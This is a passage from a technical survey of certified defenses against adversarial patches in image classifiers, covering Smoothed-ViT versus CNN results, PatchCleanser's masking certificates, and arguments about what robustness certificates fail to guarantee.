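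A ViT can drop every token that lies entirely outside the strip, leaving at most 42 of the 196 patch tokens. A CNN has to process the blacked-out area too. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for adversarial patches covering 2 percent of the image, and the time needed to classify 1,024 images.

| Model | Strip width | Clean | Certified | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, undefended | – | 81.8 | – | 0.95 |
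| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5 | 18.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 19 | 61.4 | 28.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2 | 38.2 | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, every tenth strip | 19 | 68.3 | 36.9 | 3.2 |

ViT-S beats ResNet-50, a CNN of similar size, by 13 points of certified accuracy and is ten times faster. On whole images without the defense, its accuracy is only 3.8 points higher, so better general accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole 13-point gap. Using every tenth strip makes ViT-B nearly ten times faster and lowers its certified accuracy by 1.4 points.

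PatchCleanser, a later method, hides the patch and keeps the rest of the image visible. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. If the predictions under the single masks disagree, the method adds a second mask to decide which prediction to trust. The certificate requires the model to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The prediction under a mask that covers the patch is then correct and stays correct whatever second mask is added. A wrong prediction under any other mask changes when the second mask covers the patch, so the method rejects it.

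*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reaches 83.9 percent clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1 percent certified accuracy against a patch covering 2 percent of the image. Newer patch certifiers often build on ViTs as well, as *CertMask* (2025) and *MRCert* (2026) do.

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy depends heavily on whether the model has learned to classify masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two CNNs, using 666 forward passes per image to test 36 masks singly and in every pair. With ordinary training, 1.7 and 4.8 percent of test images were certified. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5 and 60.0 percent, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Anyone comparing certified patch accuracy with and without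 a new module therefore has to give both models the same training on masked images.

### What a certificate leaves open

Each certificate covers one threat model. Smoothed-ViT allows any content inside one square but no change outside it, while randomized smoothing limits the perturbation's ℓ₂ length. The ℓ₂ limit is strict for large images. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel image by 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, gives an ℓ₂ length of 6.1. A certified radius of 1 therefore guarantees protection only up to 0.66/255 per value, about a sixth of that budget, though the model might withstand larger changes.

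A certificate also depends on correct code. A common method for estimating a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of GloRo, a Lipschitz certifier, in which one model had certificates for 98.42 percent of a test set of handwritten digits. At most 1.58 percent of the images should therefore have had adversarial examples within the certified distance, but the auditors found more.

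Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If an attacker has pushed an image well past the decision boundary, the wrong label can also be certified, so a defender can't use certificates to tell attacked images from clean ones. An attacker who sees the certified radius also learns where not to search. Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

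They accept that partial protection is still an improvement, but expect the false sense of security to outweigh the benefit. They also consider the reply that certificates are currently meant for specialists who understand their limits, and answer that people without technical training will rely on the same claims as the methods spread.

The objection from Cullen and colleagues applies mainly to deployed systems, where nobody knows the correct label or whether an image has already been altered. On a labeled test set of clean images, certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so a sound certificate gives a lower bound on accuracy against an attacker who stays within the budget. They accept that such an attacker cannot change a certified prediction. A deployed system may still face attackers who exceed the budget.
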